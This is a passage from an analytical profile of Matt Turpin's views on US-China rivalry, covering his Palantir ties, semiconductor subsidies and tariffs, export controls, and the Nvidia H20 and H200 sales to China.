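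Abroad, Turpin's approach relies on alliances. He endorsed the aim of the Biden administration's 2022 Indo-Pacific strategy, which was to shape the environment around the PRC without trying to change the country itself. He cited as successes the August 2023 Camp David summit with Japan and South Korea and work with Europe on "de-risking", or reducing dependence on China in sensitive areas without ending trade. Nye praised the same summit and recommended much the same approach to alliances, so the two disagreed less about policy than it might seem from their dispute over the label.

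They differ more on how the rivalry should end. Turpin thinks a country in a cold war should try to outlast the other side and prevail without a war, and he told the live audience that the Soviet collapse made it reasonable to expect such an outcome. Nye thought that seeking a similar transformation of China would probably fail, and Kim called the outright defeat of either country an unrealistic goal. Turpin's aim is also hard to reconcile with his account of the party. Leaders who already fear that the United States wants to end their rule would have little reason to believe that it only wants to shape their surroundings.

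On Taiwan, he argued at the live debate that the existing arrangement reflected the conditions of the 1970s, when China lacked the power to take the island, wanted American help against the Soviet Union and needed time to develop its economy, and Taiwan was a dictatorship under martial law. None of this is still true, and he thinks Beijing has "lost Taiwan" because its people won't give up their democracy. He therefore expects the status quo to break down, but admitted that he had no good answer for what should replace it. Kim accepted that conditions had changed but still favoured deterring an attack while assuring Beijing that Washington would not prejudge the outcome. Turpin's argument gives reasons to doubt that this approach will work indefinitely.

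### Palantir's commercial interest

Palantir sells software that combines data from many sources for search and analysis. Its US government customers include the armed forces, intelligence agencies and immigration authorities. Its Maven Smart System grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. Mike Gallagher, a former congressman, heads its defence business. He was the founding chairman of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, according to EXIM's *Mike Gallagher*. The watchdog group Tech Transparency Project names Turpin in *Working the Refs* among the former officials it says are helping Palantir "burrow deep inside the U.S. defense establishment".

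Turpin is paid by Palantir, which could gain if his argument prevails, and readers may reasonably take this into account. If Washington accepts that it faces decades of rivalry with China, it will probably buy more military software, which Palantir is well placed to sell. This does not establish his motives, and he held some of these views before he took the job. In June 2019, while still a government official, he told RAND's researchers about the danger of American companies spreading military technology abroad.

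The Wire China and The Hill disclosed Turpin's position at Palantir beneath his articles, and Brookings listed it for the live debate. He did not discuss the company's interest in either article or in his contributions to the written debate.

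## Writing on semiconductors and export controls

Turpin's most detailed policy proposals concern semiconductors. He and Robert Daly, a specialist in US-China relations, wrote the chapter "Mitigating the Impact of China's Nonmarket Behavior in Semiconductors" for *Silicon Triangle*, a 2023 report by the Hoover Institution and the Asia Society. In August 2023, Turpin explained the chapter's argument in a recorded Hoover talk and credited Daly with everything good in the chapter. He was probably being polite, but the remark leaves it unclear which of them first proposed each remedy.

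Nonmarket behaviour is state help that gives a country's companies an advantage they would not have in open competition. Turpin's list includes subsidies, along with the hacking and pressure to hand over technology that the Section 301 investigation had found. China has used these methods in many industries, but he argues for treating chips differently because American military strength has relied on them since the first ones went into missiles and spacecraft, and because almost every other industry now needs them. A smartphone contains about 160. He notes that Penny Pritzker, Obama's commerce secretary, had already set out the problem and a plan for responding to it in a speech days before the 2016 election.

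### How subsidies can drive out other chipmakers

The hardest problem Turpin discussed in the talk involves older chips, known as legacy or mature chips. The industry labels chip generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. According to Turpin, American officials set the threshold for export controls at about 14 nanometres and did not restrict chips of 28 nanometres and older. China already had the tools and knowledge to make those, so a ban would have achieved nothing. He expected Beijing, once cut off from the newest chips, to invest in mature ones and build far more capacity than the market needed.

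This matters for new chips as well, because companies fund research on each generation with the profits from mature chips. A new chip costs a great deal to develop and sells in small numbers at first, since few products use it yet.

Some invented figures illustrate the danger. Suppose an American firm and a Chinese firm each spend $2.00 to make the same mature chip. The American firm sells 100 million a year at $2.50, which leaves it $50 million for research. If the Chinese government gives its firm a subsidy of 60 cents a chip, that firm can charge $1.60, 40 cents below the cost of production, and still earn 20 cents on each one. If the American firm matches that price, it loses $40 million a year. If it keeps charging $2.50, it loses most of its customers. Either way it has little or nothing left for research, and if it closes, the Chinese firm can raise its price.

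The price rise is the least certain step. A closed chip factory is expensive to replace, which protects the surviving producer, but a large enough increase would give producers in other countries a reason to expand. The loss of research money begins as soon as the price falls, whether or not it later rises.

Turpin thinks the US armed forces are especially exposed. People replace their phones every couple of years, but a destroyer built in the early 2000s runs on chips of about that age, as do many military aircraft. Beijing can also steer demand for chips, because factories in China assemble most of the world's consumer electronics. Beijing had recently acted to keep memory chips made by the American company Micron out of electronics assembled there. Turpin acknowledged that South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix were picking up the sales, but he expected Chinese producers to replace them eventually.

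### Tariffs before the damage is done

American law already allows two kinds of duty against unfairly cheap imports. Anti-dumping duties apply when a foreign company sells at an unfairly low price, and countervailing duties offset a foreign government's subsidy. Turpin's complaint is that both usually come too late, after American companies have lost sales and dismissed workers. He and Daly thought Beijing's next moves were "entirely predictable", so the government should act first. Turpin described two ways to do it:

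- The US Trade Representative could open a Section 301 investigation, under the law behind the 2018 tariffs, into whether China's chip expansion was likely to harm American trade. The government could then put tariffs on products containing Chinese chips.
- The Commerce Department and the International Trade Commission could impose anti-dumping and countervailing duties before American producers suffered losses.

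Turpin said these agencies had the authority to act immediately. This claim is more convincing for the first proposal than for the second because, by his own account, the rules on duties deal almost entirely with harm that has already happened. Imposing duties before harm occurs would probably require Congress to change the law or officials to interpret it more broadly.

In the invented example, a 25 per cent tariff would raise the price of the Chinese chip from $1.60 to $2.00. The American firm could match that price without a loss but would still earn nothing for research. Restoring the old price of $2.50 would take a tariff of about 56 per cent, which American buyers would pay for. The tariff would protect the firm only in the United States, and the firm would still face the subsidised price elsewhere unless other governments did the same. Customs officers would also have to find out whose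 chips were inside each imported laptop or car. Turpin's proposal is sound about timing, but a tariff by one country could only partly solve the problem he describes.

He saw the same gap in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States. He supported the act as a break with leaving the industry to the market, because Chinese practices had made it hard for American companies to compete fairly. But as far as he knew, it did little to address China's response to export controls. If China flooded the market with mature chips, a new American factory making them would face the same prices as an old one.

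### Restricting both technology and investment

The United States has controlled chip exports almost since chips were invented. It relaxed the rules for China in the 1990s and early 2000s, when China was becoming the centre of electronics manufacturing and its factories needed advanced parts. Turpin says Beijing also used this access to get chips for its military. For years Washington responded by restricting particular buyers, such as through the Entity List, but a new front company could replace a restricted one almost immediately.

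On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China as a whole. Turpin compared this to the export controls on the Soviet Union. He also compared the administration's work with Japan, the Netherlands and other chipmaking countries to CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies had coordinated those controls.

In September 2022, a month before the new rules, Turpin told Politico that there was no way to detect chips passed on from China to Russia. If he was right, a Chinese buyer's promise about who will ultimately use a chip offers little assurance, which is a good argument for a rule covering all of China. Such a rule wouldn't end the problem, because a front company can buy chips in a third country and send them to China.

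Turpin thinks Washington needs three kinds of restriction: export controls, reviews of foreign acquisitions, and limits on the American money and expertise that go to rivals. A rival that can't buy an advanced product may try to buy the company that makes it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which dates from the 1970s, reviews such purchases. The rival may also use American money and expertise to build its own company, and in 2023 the United States had few rules to stop China from doing this. The three restrictions depend on one another, since a ban on selling a machine achieves much less if American investors can fund a Chinese copy.

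President Biden signed an order on investment in China the week Turpin gave his talk. Turpin called it "a very tentative first step" and said it was not nearly enough. Officials had studied the problem for years, and the Treasury would need about another year to write the rules. Turpin also wanted Congress to pass a law on the subject, as it had for the investment committee after a president created it.

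Turpin hoped that such rules would encourage companies to put less of their business in China. He noted that Sequoia, an investment firm, and Dentons, a law firm, had decided to split off their Chinese operations. But he thought Beijing was doing the most to drive investors away, by putting security ahead of the economy. If so, these splits are weak evidence that American restrictions were working.

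### The argument with Nvidia over the H20

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia, the largest designer of such chips, made to comply with American export rules. Becher recounts in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* that the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. In August the government agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Analysts who spoke to Fortune (2025) regarded the deal as a one-off product of trade negotiations.

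In his newsletter of 17 August 2025, Turpin attacked Nvidia's case for selling to China but gave no explicit verdict on the reversal. Nvidia had posted that export controls hadn't slowed China and had "only stifled U.S. economic and technology leadership", and linked to a letter in *The Wall Street Journal* by Aaron Ginn, who runs an AI data centre company with close commercial ties to Nvidia. Ginn was answering Matt Pottinger and Liza Tobin, Turpin's former White House colleagues. In the text of the letter posted on Tom's Hardware, he agreed with them that the United States must win the AI race but called the controls a failure.

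Turpin (2025), in *A Tale of Two Narratives*, replied that the controls weren't limiting Nvidia's revenue, because customers wanted more chips than Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC, could produce. If a company can sell everything it makes, a ban in one country changes who gets the chips but not how many it sells. This is his best argument, though it works less well for the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and could not necessarily sell elsewhere on the same terms. Kurtenbach (2025) reported the July approval in *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*, a headline that suggests a good deal of money was at stake. The argument also holds only while the shortage lasts, and by the time it ends, Chinese customers may have built their systems around Huawei's chips and software.

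Turpin then argued that Nvidia was holding back its own research. He said its spending on research and development had fallen from 27.2 per cent of revenue in 2023 to 14.2 per cent in 2024, and that forecasts put it at 9.9 per cent for 2025. At the 2023 rate, it would have spent close to $36 billion in 2025, about the price of a factory for the most advanced chips. Instead, he wrote, it had spent more than $89 billion since 2023 on buying back shares.

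These figures show less than he suggests. He called Nvidia's research spending essentially flat, but if revenue more than doubled each year, as he said, that spending must have risen by at least 4 per cent in the first year and 39 per cent in the second. Research fell as a share of revenue because sales grew so fast. The $89 billion also seems too high. It matches the sum of $25 billion for August 2023, $50 billion for August 2024 and $14.4 billion for early 2025, but the first two were amounts that Nvidia's board had authorised for buybacks, to be spent over time. Turpin did warn that he might be wrong to think the total exceeded everything Nvidia had ever spent on research.

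Turpin compared Nvidia with Intel, once the leading American chipmaker. He wrote that Intel spent nearly $60 billion of its revenue between 2017 and 2020 on pleasing short-term investors while its research budget stagnated, and then lost its lead in manufacturing. In 2017 and 2018, Intel also lobbied for looser controls on sales to China, arguing that Chinese customers would become dependent on its technology. Turpin did not predict the same decline for Nvidia, but the example shows that a company can lobby for access to China in the name of American leadership while losing that leadership for other reasons.

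Even if Turpin is right about buybacks, he has answered only half of Nvidia's claim, because how the company spends its money has no bearing on whether the controls slowed China. On that question, he relied mainly on Pottinger and Tobin, whose article he put first on that week's reading list. They wrote that the head of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had called American bans on advanced chips the company's biggest challenge. They added that an executive at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, had expected the H20 ban to widen the American lead.

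Pottinger has campaigned against the sales much more openly than Turpin. He signed a letter against H20 sales on 28 July 2025, but Turpin is not among its twenty signatories. That December, Pottinger and Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, argued in *The New York Times* against selling more advanced chips, according to the Hoover Institution's *Hoover Daily Report* (2025). Pottinger also testified in January 2026.

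### Whether controls speed up China's self-reliance

On 8 December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a more advanced AI chip, to "approved customers" in China, with the government taking 25 per cent of the revenue (Fortune, 2025). Turpin writes every week and may well have commented, but no statement by him on the approval has been found. His August 2025 criticism of Nvidia's argument does not establish what he thought of the approval.

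The main objection to export controls is that they cost American companies revenue and encourage China to make its own chips. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier, which then has money to improve. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, concluded that American controls had accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. Trump reasoned similarly about Nvidia's H200 chip. According to Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), he decided that selling it carried less risk because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, called the decision a good one.

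Turpin had offered a partial answer in his 2023 talk. Beijing put semiconductors at the centre of its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, seven years before the October 2022 controls, because it already saw its dependence on foreign chips as a weakness. The controls may have sped up an effort that was already under way. He also accepted that each American restriction would provoke a Chinese response, so he wanted tariffs on mature chips ready in advance. He expected the controls to stop China from catching up in the most advanced chips "at least in the near to medium term".

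The evidence on that forecast is mixed. A former Biden administration official argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the controls were working and that Huawei could not catch up with Nvidia. Huawei can match an Nvidia system's performance by connecting a larger number of weaker chips, so a comparable system doesn't prove that Huawei makes comparable chips or enough of them. But experts cited by Fortune in August 2025 put the American lead in AI and semiconductors at one to two years at most. Neither assessment shows how large the lead would have been without controls.

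Turpin's own comments on rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors, give some support to the case for selling Nvidia's chips to China. In the August 2025 newsletter he welcomed new American magnet factories and warned that a deal with Beijing would "destroy these nascent efforts" at self-sufficiency. If access to Chinese magnets can ruin American producers, access to Nvidia's chips should be able to weaken Huawei, which was part of the reason for selling the H200.

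The difference is that Beijing can refuse to buy. Within days of the approval, David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, said China was rejecting the chips in favour of its own (Bloomberg, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy* describes a debate among Chinese commentators over whether to buy H200s or rely on domestic chips. When Washington formally approved exports on 13 January 2026, Chinese customs told brokers that the chips could not enter the country, according to an opinion article by Yang (2026). Officials had already told technology companies not to buy them unless absolutely necessary.

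A government that controls purchases in this way can import the few chips it most needs and reserve the rest of the market for its own producers. Selling chips to China then does little to keep it dependent on them, as Rhodium Group analysts had warned after the H20 reversal. This fits Turpin's view that Beijing would pursue self-reliance whatever Washington did. But it also makes the dispute matter less, because chips that Beijing keeps out neither earn Nvidia revenue nor help the Chinese military.

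### AI as a source of national power

In the same newsletter, Turpin argues that the industrial powers of the twentieth century set the international rules because they had mastered engines, fuels, assembly lines and large organisations. He thinks that in this century, mastering a new combination of batteries, electric motors, power electronics (the components that manage large flows of electricity) and software will give countries that power. He estimates that the United States leads in software, trails China in batteries and motors, and is about level in power electronics.

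Turpin writes that AI "is simply software" and acts on the physical world through the other three. He therefore rejects the idea that the United States can keep the profitable design work and leave manufacturing to others. He had earlier made a narrower version of this argument about mature chips, whose sales pay for advanced ones.

In both the talk and the newsletter, Turpin treats AI as a source of national power and doesn't discuss AI safety, the problem of keeping advanced systems from causing serious harm. He also doesn't explain why one country must have all four technologies itself. The export controls he praised in 2023 worked through Japan, the Netherlands and other allies, each of which supplied something the United States lacked. Allies could supply batteries and motors in the same way.
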